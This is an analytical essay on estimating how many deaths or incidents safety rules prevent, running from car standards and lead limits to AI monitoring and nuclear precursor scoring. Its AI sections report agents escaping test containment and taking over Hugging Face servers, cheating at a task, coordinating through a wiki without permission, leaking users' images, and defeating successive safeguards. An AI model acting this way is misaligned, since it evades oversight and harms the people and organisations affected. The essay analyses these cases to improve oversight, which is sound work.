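Even when a safety improvement coincides with a new rule, it can be unclear how much the rule contributed. In the 1970s, manufacturers stopped making "true hardtops", cars without a full pillar between the front and back side windows. A roof-strength standard took effect in 1973, and the design change saved an estimated 4,913 lives by 2012. But most cars had already been strong enough to pass, and cars that had always had full pillars became no safer after the standard took effect. Long, low hardtops were also going out of fashion. Kahane included the 4,913 lives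 without trying to determine how many the standard saved.

A later NHTSA report, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), tried to separate voluntary adoption from adoption due to the standards. It looked up the share of new vehicles that had each technology just before the agency proposed to require it. It treated that share as voluntary from then on and attributed any further increase to the standard. If 30% of new cars had a technology before the proposal and 100% had it two years later, the report credits the standard with the other 70%.

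Their annual figures for 1968 to 2019 add up to about 552,000 lives saved by the standards and 309,000 by voluntary installation, or 861,000 in total. This is higher than Kahane's total mainly because it covers seven more years. For 1968 to 2012, the two reports' totals are within about 400 lives of each other.

NHTSA's announcement of the research, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with preventing "more than 860,000 deaths". The agency calculated that equipment that manufacturers installed voluntarily prevented more than a third of those deaths.

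Even the 552,000 depends on the questionable assumption that voluntary installation would have stopped growing on the day of the proposal. If the share in the example would have risen from 30% to 60% without the standard, the standard accounts for 40% of cars instead of 70%. Buyers did put pressure on manufacturers. IIHS, a safety institute funded by insurers, attributes improvements in car design to consumer ratings as well as federal standards, and its own crash tests have encouraged manufacturers to exceed the standards since 1995. The estimate could also be too low, because a company that expected a rule might have installed the equipment before the official proposal, and Simons and colleagues would then have counted it as voluntary. But 552,000 is still more likely to be too high than too low, because popular safety features tend to spread.

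If analysts credit each rule with every life that would be lost without it, they can also count the same people twice. The number of lives seat belts saved each year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, mainly because new state laws made people wear belts that had been in their cars for years. But many of those cars might have had no belts without the federal standard, so the standard and the state laws would both get credit for many of the same lives.

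### Following a chemical from the exhaust to the blood

Toxicologists use a longer version of the calculation. A restriction on a chemical lowers emissions, lower emissions reduce the amount that people breathe or swallow, and a dose-response curve converts the smaller dose into fewer cases of disease:

cases avoided = people exposed × (risk at the old dose − risk at the new dose)

Lead in petrol is a good example because doctors can measure the dose directly. Annest and colleagues (1983), in *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980*, found that average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by about 37% in four years, and considered the reduction of lead in petrol the most likely explanation. Blood samples showed how much lead people had absorbed, so the analysts did not have to model how exhaust fumes reach people's lungs.

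The last step is more difficult. Suppose the average level in a million children drops from 15 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and each microgram adds one percentage point to the risk of some illness. The reduction then prevents 50,000 cases. If lead were harmless below 12 micrograms, only the drop from 15 to 12 would count, and the same blood samples would imply 30,000. (The figures are invented, and in reality scientists have found no safe level of lead.)

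It is also unclear which rule should get the credit. The United States limited the lead content of petrol, but separate limits on other exhaust pollutants had already led manufacturers to fit catalytic converters, and leaded petrol ruins these converters. New cars therefore needed unleaded petrol anyway, so an estimate for the lead limits alone should leave out the part of the decline that came from those cars.

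### Testing the world that the Montreal Protocol avoided

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty affected the whole planet, so atmospheric scientists have had to simulate a world without it. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman and colleagues (2009) assumed that CFC production would have grown by 3% a year. In their simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

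Researchers can test much of the science behind this result against measurements. A model given the actual emissions should reproduce the measured CFC concentrations and ozone levels. Researchers can also use measurements to check compliance. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported that emissions of this banned gas had risen by about a quarter after 2012, even though countries reported almost no production. Other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Someone who calculated the treaty's benefits from the official reports would have missed the increase.

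The 3% growth rate, by contrast, cannot be measured, because it describes what factories would have produced without a treaty. Between 1987 and 2065, growth of 3% a year multiplies production by ten, while growth of 1% slightly more than doubles it. Some countries had already banned CFCs in most spray cans before 1987, so production might have grown more slowly than 3% even without a treaty. The atmospheric part of the estimate is therefore much more reliable than the economic part, but the conclusion that the treaty prevented serious damage does not require exactly 3%.

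### An avoided-loss formula for AI systems

A seat belt works if it is there and the passenger wears it. Monitoring an AI agent prevents harm only if someone notices a failure, responds in time and manages to contain it. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed framework for deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to deploy, includes a formula for this sequence:

r = 1 − d × t × c

expected avoided loss = X × (r0 − r1)

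X is the expected loss without monitoring. It equals the chance of a failure, times the chance that the failure causes harm, times the average size of the harm. The chance of detecting a failure is d, the chance of then acting in time is t, and the chance that timely action contains the failure is c. The share of the loss that remains is r, with r0 for the old monitoring policy and r1 for the new one.

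Suppose that X is 100, and that monitoring detects half of all failures before a rule and 90% afterwards:

| Monitoring | d | t | c | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Better detection | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 64 |
| Faster response | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 64 |
| Both improvements | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 35.2 |

Better detection reduces the expected loss by 16, and so does a faster response. Doing both reduces it by 44.8, more than the sum of the two, because each makes the other more useful. Even perfect detection would leave a loss of 60 if nobody responded any faster.

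This is a problem for laws that mainly require companies to report incidents. California gives companies 15 days to report, which is far longer than the attack on Hugging Face lasted. A report that arrives after an attack ends cannot raise t for that attack, although it may help people stop the next one.

Srivastava lists several assumptions behind the formula. Monitoring must not change how often failures occur or how severe the resulting harm is, contained failures must cause no harm, and failures that escape must be as likely to cause harm as failures in general. The last assumption is doubtful for AI agents that can hide their activity. In the second row, monitoring contains 36% of all failures. If most of these are harmless mistakes and monitoring contains only 10% of the failures that would have caused harm, the expected loss is 90 instead of 64.

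### Why the two losses must share their uncertainty

Nobody knows X precisely, so it can only be estimated as a range. In an example with invented figures, Srivastava considers 100,000 sessions with an AI agent. The expected loss without monitoring is between 1,000 and 12,000, and monitoring prevents between 25.2% and 57.6% of it. The loss with monitoring is therefore between 424 and 8,976. The two ranges of losses overlap, so comparing them doesn't show that monitoring reduces the loss, even though it prevents at least 25.2% of it.

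If an analyst subtracts these two ranges as though they were unrelated, the benefit could be anything from −7,976 to 11,576. The lower end subtracts the highest possible loss with monitoring from the lowest possible loss without it. For both to be true, X would have to be 12,000 with monitoring and 1,000 without, as if watching the agent had made its failures twelve times as costly. But X is the same unknown number in both cases. Multiplying it by the share prevented gives a range from 252 to 6,912:

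1,000 × 0.252 = 252

12,000 × 0.576 = 6,912

Given the assumptions, this range at least shows that monitoring helps. It is still very wide, mostly because the highest value of X is twelve times the lowest, while the share prevented varies by a factor of only 2.3. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore learn more about the total from better data on failures and losses than from further tests of the monitoring system.

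Tests of the safeguards are more useful, though, for deciding whether one is better than another. Srivastava suggests provoking the same failures with a control switched on and off. In a hypothetical test, 12 of 40 failures cause harm without the control and 1 of 80 with it, an estimated reduction of 96%. A cautious calculation, using the upper confidence limit for the harm rate with the control and the lower limit for the rate without it, gives a reduction of only 59%. Such a test is like comparing cars built just before and after a change, except that the failures are artificial. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the framework in practice.

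### Which inputs to AI risk models are measured?

Engineers have used similar calculations since the 1970s. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke down a nuclear accident into smaller events, such as a pump failure or an operator's mistake, and combined their probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to examine whether this method can work for advanced AI. The main obstacle it describes is that a general-purpose AI system operates in too many situations for anyone to list most of the ways it might fail, as engineers can for a reactor.

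One proposal is to describe specific scenarios, such as a criminal using AI to attack a company's network, and estimate the likelihood and damage of each. Another is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each event's probability depends on the events before it. Analysts can update such a network with results from capability tests, simulated attacks and real incidents.

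Those measurements cover only part of the chain. A test may show that a model can find a weakness in a computer system, but not how many criminals will try to use the model, how often they will succeed against a defended target or how much damage they will do. Analysts usually have to ask experts for such figures, and Jackson and colleagues note that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what that is.

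The gap is clear when the inputs are set beside those for cars:

| Input | US car standards | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that occurred | A record of every fatal crash | Incomplete incident records |
| Effectiveness of a safeguard | Comparisons of real crashes | Mostly tests with artificial failures |
| Share of cases with the safeguard | Equipment by model year, and surveys of belt use | Company data, mostly unpublished |
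| Share with it because of a rule | An assumption | An assumption |

If experts overestimate the number of attacks tenfold, the estimated number of attacks that a rule prevents will also be ten times too high. The estimated percentage of attacks prevented can still be right, because the error multiplies the totals with and without the rule by the same factor. An AI risk model is therefore more useful for comparing safeguards than for estimating how many incidents a law has averted.

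Simulations can also include the regulator. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, 51 customer groups, four types of funder, the media, an evaluator and a regulator that imposes increasingly strict measures. In some versions, language models make the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator. The simulation runs for 40 rounds of one simulated month each.

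Some parts of the simulation resemble real institutions. The first four benchmarks, for example, are based on existing tests. But Dave and colleagues set the customers' needs by hand and fixed the mix of incidents in advance, at 50% minor, 31% moderate, 12% major and 7% critical. They also assumed that spending on safety makes incidents less likely, so if the simulated regulator made developers spend more on safety and incidents fell, the result would partly reflect that assumption. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not predictions, and they used it to study benchmark design, not to count averted incidents. It could suggest unexpected side effects of a rule that researchers might then look for in real data.

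### How much of the harm could SB 1047 have reached?

Critics of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, argued that it would have done nothing about many harms AI was already causing. This is a claim about the addressable share, the part of the total harm that a rule could affect. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it aimed to prevent mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. It would not have covered a fraudster who imitates someone's voice with a small, free program, so its addressable share of that kind of fraud was close to zero.

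A bill that covers only the largest models can still prevent losses, even if most of the harm comes from smaller programs. Suppose AI causes losses of $1 billion a year, with $700 million from fraud with small programs and $300 million from agents that run on the largest models. If a rule for large models makes 80% of those agents adopt a safeguard they would otherwise have lacked, and the safeguard prevents half of the losses, the rule averts $120 million a year. Critics and supporters could agree on that figure, and that the rule does not affect 70% of the harm, but disagree about whether the benefit is worth the cost.

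Senator Wiener's belief that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach also concerns only the addressable share. If he is right, the breach counts as a harm the bill could have affected. Whether the bill would have prevented it depends on the other two factors: whether OpenAI would have added safeguards it did not already have, and whether those safeguards would have kept the agents inside the test environment.

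The addressable share can also change after a law passes. In his veto message, Governor Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered. If agents on the largest models caused only $100 million of the $1 billion because cheaper models had caught up, the same rule would avert $40 million a year instead of $120 million, even with full compliance and equally effective safeguards. An estimate for an AI rule therefore needs a separate addressable share for each year. It should also cover harms that have not happened yet, for which analysts have little evidence beyond expert forecasts. SB 1047 was mainly about such harms, so a list of the incidents it would have missed is weak evidence of whether it would have achieved its purpose.

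## Measuring protection against rare catastrophes

The disasters that most worried supporters of SB 1047 had never happened. When a rule targets such harms, there may be no catastrophes before or after it takes effect, whether it works perfectly or does nothing. Evaluators need to know how much they can infer from the absence of catastrophes, and what they could measure instead.

### What a quiet record rules out

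Let p be the chance of a disaster in one trial, such as one patient's treatment or one year of AI use. If the trials are independent, the chance of no disaster in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

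p ≈ 3 / n

If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a heart attack, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 500, by what statisticians call the rule of three. Drug regulators require companies to use this rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The paper adds that the result can be paradoxical, because small trials can give a very rare side effect an official frequency far above the true one.

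Suppose California goes ten years under SB 53 without an AI catastrophe. The yearly risk could still be as high as one in four, since the 95% upper confidence bound is 26%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but AI systems change within months.

Like any incident count, a clean record also depends on how hard people looked. A catastrophe would be hard to miss, but people can easily overlook smaller warnings. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face breach, AI developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

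### How many years a comparison needs

Serious incidents that happen now and then are easier to study, but not by much. Suppose they occur twice a year and a rule halves them. The power of a study is the probability that it will detect an effect that exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For a simple comparison of counts before and after the rule, the number of years needed on each side is approximately:

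years = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) / (a − b)²

Here a is the yearly number of incidents without the rule and b is the number with it. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The sum a + b appears because random counts vary more when they are larger. With a = 2 and b = 1, the answer is between 23 and 24 years. Other assumptions change it a great deal:

| Incidents a year without the rule | Incidents a year with the rule | Years needed on each side |
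|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 23.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 470 |

For a law that took effect in January 2026, the second row would require data from 2002 to 2049, but there were no frontier AI developers in 2002. A study that compared five years on each side would have a power of only about 25%, so about three times out of four it would find no significant effect, even though the rule had prevented about five serious incidents.

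Self-driving cars pose the same problem in miles instead of years. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, used the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

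That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human one, demonstrating the difference with 80% power would take about 11 billion miles, or more than 500 years for the same fleet. Fleets have grown since then, but even 5,000 cars would need about ten years, and companies would replace the software many times before the test ended. Even these figures are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as fixed and exactly known, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

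Measuring more common outcomes takes much less driving. The 11 billion miles needed for deaths fall to 161 million for injuries, which are about 70 times as frequent, and to 65 million for crashes of all kinds. This helps only if the common outcome is a good guide to the rare one. For example, software that prevents low-speed scrapes may do nothing to prevent the high-speed collisions that kill people.

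### How the nuclear regulator scores near misses

Nuclear engineers studied precursors, events that stop partway to a serious accident, because these are more common than serious accidents and have a known connection to them. In 1978, a committee that had reviewed the Reactor Safety Study recommended analysing such events with the study's methods. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to do so.

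The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. Power plants report abnormal events to the regulator, and an initial screening removes about 85% of the reports. For the serious events that remain, analysts mark the failed equipment as failed in a computer model of the plant's possible accidents and leave everything else at its usual probability. They then use the model to calculate the chance that the event would have ended in damage to the reactor core.

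Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity and one of its two emergency generators doesn't work. If the other generator has a 2% chance of failing, and the staff then have a 10% chance of not restoring power in time, the score is:

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002

The figures are invented, but a real event had the same score. In February 1996, a transformer at the Catawba 2 reactor shorted during a storm and cut off outside power. Both generators started, but a breaker left one of them disconnected for nearly two and a half hours. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 2 in 1,000.

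When a fault is found without any such emergency, the score is the extra probability of core damage over the time the fault lasted. If a broken pump raises the yearly probability from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000 and nobody notices for six months, the score is 1 in 100,000. An event generally counts as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000. As of 2024, the most recent significant precursor was at Davis-Besse in 2002, where the lid of the reactor vessel had cracked and degraded. It scored 6 in 1,000.

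The sum of the scores estimates how many accidents to expect from events like these. If the scores added up to 0.020 in the ten years before a rule and 0.008 in the ten years after it, the expected number of accidents would have fallen by 0.012. An evaluator could make this comparison even if neither decade had an accident, but would still have to show that the rule caused the fall.

### What the scores leave out

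The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted ten precursors in 2024 and 74 in the ten years to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. An index of the total risk from precursors showed no significant trend (p = 0.7). The NRC takes the lack of a significant increase as a sign that its oversight remains effective.

That conclusion is too strong. With about seven precursors a year, a significance test could easily miss a moderate increase. The trend would also be flat if plants had managed the risk equally well under lighter oversight. Two events accounted for about 65% of the decade's total risk, so the index depends mostly on whether one or two severe events happen to fall in a given period. The number of other events, 72, could have halved without much effect on the index.

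The basic objection to the method is that each score depends on a model and omits any accident path missing from that model. Most of the NRC's plant models omit fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge these separately. The programme does not cover security incidents. Adding the scores can also overstate the danger, because one accident path may pass through several precursors, and each precursor's score then includes the probability of the same accident.

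Changes in the method also affect the trend. The NRC has included earthquakes in its scores for faulty equipment since 2018 and high winds since 2020, so the same fault may now score higher than it did in 2015. Whether an event counts as a precursor can also depend on its type. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 scored 6 in a million but did not count, because the threshold for sudden shutdowns at that plant is 18 in a million. A faulty valve at South Texas did count, with a lower provisional score of 3 in a million.

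### A precursor programme for AI agents

Scoring AI incidents this way would first require agreement on an accident sequence. In one possible sequence for escaping agents, an agent tries to get round its restrictions, the test environment fails to hold it, the agent takes control of outside computers, nobody stops it in time, and it disrupts a system on which many lives depend. No such sequence has official status. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage and notes that comparing many incidents requires a common classification and reporting system.

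Regulators would also need records of near misses, including attempts that safeguards blocked. If an agent escapes once, the probability that it escapes on its next attempt depends on whether it had tried five times or 50,000 times. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) found that none of the incident reports and evaluations it examined recorded enough to estimate this probability. It proposes recording every attempt and whether anything blocked it. The records would also show when a test ended only because the agent had used up its budget. An agent that failed 50 times before its budget ran out might have succeeded on the 51st attempt, and by the rule of three its chance of success per attempt could be as high as 6%.

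The hardest part is estimating the probability of each remaining step. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents completed the first three steps of the sequence above. Suppose agents like these then had a 5% chance of reaching a critical system and a 10% chance that nobody would stop them first. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.005. But if experts' estimates of the chance of reaching a critical system ranged from 0.1% to 10%, the score could be anything from 0.0001 to 0.01. Nuclear analysts can base the equivalent estimates on decades of tests of pumps and generators.

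Multiplying the probabilities of each step is also unreliable for AI. Unlike a flooded pump, an agent can learn how to disable the next safeguard, and an agent skilful enough to defeat one safeguard is more likely than average to defeat another. If analysts took the second probability from tests on ordinary agents, the combined probability would be too low, and it would become outdated with the next model.

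### Which incidents of 2026 could count?

Kennedy (2026), in *Agentic containment escapes*, reviewed the incidents that AI companies disclosed in the summer and autumn. Set against the sequence for escaping agents, they and two other events differ a lot in what they could contribute:

| Event | Use as a precursor |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and took over servers at Hugging Face | Yes: several safeguards failed in turn |
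| Anthropic's and Meta's agents acted against real organisations' systems because of misconfigured tests | Yes, but as a missing safeguard, not a defeated one |
| OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to exchange answers | Weak: they coordinated without permission but did not take control of anything |
| OpenAI's agents uploaded 53 users' images to outside websites | No: this was a breach of privacy, not a step towards the accident |
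| A false AI-generated report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship | Yes, but for a military clash |
| Researchers showed that freely available models could run a computer worm | No: this was an experiment |

In the cases at Anthropic and Meta, people had set up containment wrongly. These cases show how often that happens, but not whether containment would hold if it were set up properly. Counting them together with the Hugging Face breach would mix two different probabilities.

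The clearest near miss outside computer security involved a ship. *The gate that was never there* (Churchill, 2026) relays a CNN report that in spring 2026 a chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air and a boarding party was ready when officials realised that the claim had come from a chatbot. Almost every step had failed, so the score for a clash would be high, but that score would belong to a separate sequence with its own safeguards.

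Researchers at the University of Toronto created the worm that Matias and Zhang describe. Experiments like this can help estimate the probability of a step, but counting them as incidents would make the world look more dangerous whenever researchers ran more of them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sensibly keeps a separate category for failures that someone deliberately provoked in a test.

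An agent's goal should also affect its score. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says that the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated at its task. If so, it had no reason to continue once it had the answers, which makes the later steps less likely. An agent with the same skills but a more harmful task should get a higher score for an identical break-in.

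There may soon be too many candidates to analyse. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour in September, according to an Axios report that Parekh (2026) discusses in *AI*. If 20,000 of them were screened as strictly as the NRC screens its events, about 3,000 would remain, compared with the 24 the NRC had left to analyse in 2024.

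### Break-even analysis

When officials cannot estimate a catastrophe's probability, they can turn the question round and calculate how much harm a rule would have to prevent to justify its cost. Suppose an AI rule costs $200 million a year and the catastrophe it addresses would cost $50 billion:

$200 million / $50 billion = 0.004

To break even, the rule must lower the yearly probability of the catastrophe by at least 0.4 percentage points. A rule that halves the risk would do this only if the risk without it is at least 0.8% a year, or about one catastrophe every 125 years.

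Circular A-4, the US government's guide to regulatory analysis, has recommended this kind of calculation since 2003 for benefits that an agency can't quantify. Security agencies rely on it because nobody can credibly forecast terrorist attacks. The Transportation Security Administration, for example, used it for its rule on airport body scanners. Its analysts could estimate the cost of the scanners and of a successful attack on an aircraft, and from these calculate how often the scanners would have to prevent an attack to break even.

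Break-even analysis gives a threshold but no evidence that the rule meets it. For the AI rule above, it would take about 375 years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly risk was below 0.8%. The analysis is still useful when the threshold is implausibly high. If even the most worried experts put the yearly risk at 0.1%, eliminating it would save an average of $50 million a year, and a rule that costs $200 million would need some other justification.

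The threshold also becomes less informative as the imagined disaster grows, because a large enough catastrophe makes almost any rule appear to break even. For a catastrophe that would cost $5 trillion, the same rule has to lower the yearly probability by only 1 in 25,000, and no expert can say with any confidence whether it does.

Calculations that look reasonable separately can also be implausible together. Suppose ten security rules would each have to prevent one major attack every 20 years to justify their cost. Together, they would have to prevent one every two years. If only one attack was likely every ten years without any of the rules, at most two of the ten could be worth their cost. Agencies usually assess one rule at a time, so they can miss this problem.

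### Asking experts about AI and epidemics

Break-even analysis leaves a gap where the probability should be, and one way to fill it is to ask people who know the subject. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, estimated the risk that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates for a series of hypothetical situations. The experts' median answers included these:

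| Situation | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing their models' restrictions, a requirement to keep the most advanced models proprietary, and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together they lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, they prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. But this figure applies only if AI gives half of non-experts this ability. The reduction in risk is also the difference between two medians, which may not equal the typical expert's estimate of the difference.

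Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the top team of virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their forecasts implied that the median would then rise towards 1.5%. In a later survey with different participants and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, the median was still 0.3%. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but it seems that people may change their minds less than they expect to when a hypothetical situation becomes real.

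### Forecasts that nobody can score

Nobody can check a forecast of the risk under a policy that governments never adopt. Suppose an expert predicts a 0.4% risk in 2028 with the policy and a 1.25% risk without it. Only one of these situations can occur, so nobody can score the expert's estimate of the difference, which is the benefit of the policy. Holland described the same problem for a single patient or schoolchild.

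Even the forecast for the situation that does occur will be almost impossible to assess. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. After a year without an epidemic, a forecast of 1.25% would score 0.00016 and a forecast of 0.4% would score 0.00002, where 0 is perfect. The lower forecast scores better, but a single year without an epidemic is hardly any reason to prefer it.

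A partial remedy is to ask the same people a related question that will soon have an answer. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a randomised trial. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI models from mid-2025.

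| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no significant difference. Only five novices succeeded without AI and four with it, so the trial could not have detected a modest benefit. Its result also does not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026. The trial did give a reason to trust some forecasters more than others, although the samples were small and the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

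Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose predictions about the trial had been most accurate, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. An evaluator could reasonably give these 15 more weight, but accurately predicting what novices do in a laboratory is only weak evidence of skill at predicting epidemics, which also depend on whether anyone wants to cause them.

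In the first survey, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but participants had by then seen one another's answers, and people can converge without becoming more accurate. If a rule would halve the risk of an outbreak that costs $1 trillion, its yearly benefit is $25 million at the bottom of the original range and $5 billion at the top. That gap is wide enough that it would support either side in most disputes about whether the rule is worth its cost.

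### Acting before the first catastrophe

Some people conclude that governments should not wait for good evidence, because it will not exist until a catastrophe happens. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) argues that a disaster can be predictable even if it has never occurred. Geologists expected Mount St. Helens to erupt in 1980 after more than a century of calm, although they had no statistics on reawakening volcanoes. Before September 2001, nobody had deliberately flown an airliner into a skyscraper, but the FBI had information about people training for attacks with aircraft. In both cases, anyone who required a record of similar disasters would have ignored a correct warning.

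The opposing view is that regulation should address specific risks that officials can identify. The Center for AI Policy traces this view to a memo by Michael Kratsios, then the technology lead of Donald Trump's transition team. The worry behind it is that an argument from possible catastrophe can justify any rule, because nobody can prove that a given disaster is impossible, and a large enough loss outweighs any drawback of the rule. The argument can even justify opposite rules, such as banning the release of open models because terrorists could use them, or requiring it because a single company could otherwise gain too much power.

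The volcano and hijacker examples are also a biased sample, because people remember the warnings that came true. The early forecasts of chip failures in the year 2000 sounded just as expert but were far too high.

One way to tell a serious warning from a mere possibility is to check whether the early steps toward the disaster have already happened. For two months before Mount St. Helens erupted, earthquakes shook the volcano and its north side swelled. Geologists lacked statistics on earlier eruptions, but they could measure the early steps of this one. The objection that the argument justifies anything is strong when nobody can name the steps leading to a danger, and much weaker once some of them have happened. By this standard, the case for rules on containing AI agents is considerably better than it was in 2024. The case for rules against AI-enabled epidemics rests more on tests and forecasts,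 and the one randomised trial of novices did not support it.

How much evidence a government should demand for a rule also depends on what the rule costs. The Center for AI Policy argues that even if current safety tests were worthless, the state could require companies to report what they do, because the reports would supply the missing evidence. If this reporting requirement costs $5 million a year, it breaks even if it lowers the yearly risk of a $50 billion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. A licensing scheme that costs $5 billion a year would have to lower that risk by 10 percentage points, so its supporters should be able to show that the yearly risk is at least 10%.

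## Showing that a rule stopped a particular incident

When serious incidents are too rare for statistical analysis, investigators may still be able to show that a rule stopped one. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is persuasive as a single case because we know what she decided and why, and births in other countries showed what the drug would have done. Social scientists call this kind of argument process tracing. An investigator lists the possible explanations for an outcome, works out what records each would have left, and checks which of those records exist.

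According to IIED's guide *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, evaluators can use the method to explain how a cause produced an effect, but not to estimate the net effect of an intervention. Even if we proved that a law stopped one attack, we would not know how many others it stopped or whether it caused any attacks.

### Rival explanations and their records

Suppose a company plans to release an AI agent on 1 March. A test that a new law requires reveals that outsiders can trick the agent into handing over users' passwords. The company repairs the fault and releases the agent on 22 March. The law may deserve the credit, but the delay has other possible explanations:

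| Why the company delayed | Records to look for |
|---|---|
| The law required the test | Legal advice from before the decision, and earlier plans without the test |
| Its own safety policy required the test | The same test on models from before the law |
| It feared lawsuits or bad publicity | Messages about a competitor's scandal, or questions from insurers |
| The product was not ready | Missed engineering deadlines and unrelated faults |

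An investigator has to search for all of these. Someone who looks only for the records in the first row will probably find a few, because companies write a lot about any new law that applies to them.

Some records can rule out an explanation. If the company scheduled the test before anyone had proposed the law, the law cannot be the reason for the test. Political scientists call this a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to survive. Passing a different test, the "smoking gun" test, is enough to confirm an explanation (*Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, 2014). An email that reads "we would ship on 1 March if the statute let us" would be a smoking gun. The absence of such an email would prove little, since people do not write down all their reasons.

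### Weighing a document with Bayes' rule

Most documents are less decisive than that email. Bayes' rule describes how far each one should change an investigator's mind:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of finding the evidence if the rule made the difference, divided by the chance of finding it if the rule did not. Suppose the investigator starts with a probability of 0.2 that the rule made the difference, because the company had tested earlier models voluntarily. The odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The investigator then finds a document that is ten times likelier to exist if the rule made the difference:

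0.25 × 10 = 2.5

2.5 / (1 + 2.5) ≈ 0.71

Given the document, the rule probably made the difference, but there is still more than a one in four chance that it didn't. Someone who initially put the probability that the rule made the difference at 0.05 would raise it to only 0.34 after reading the same document.

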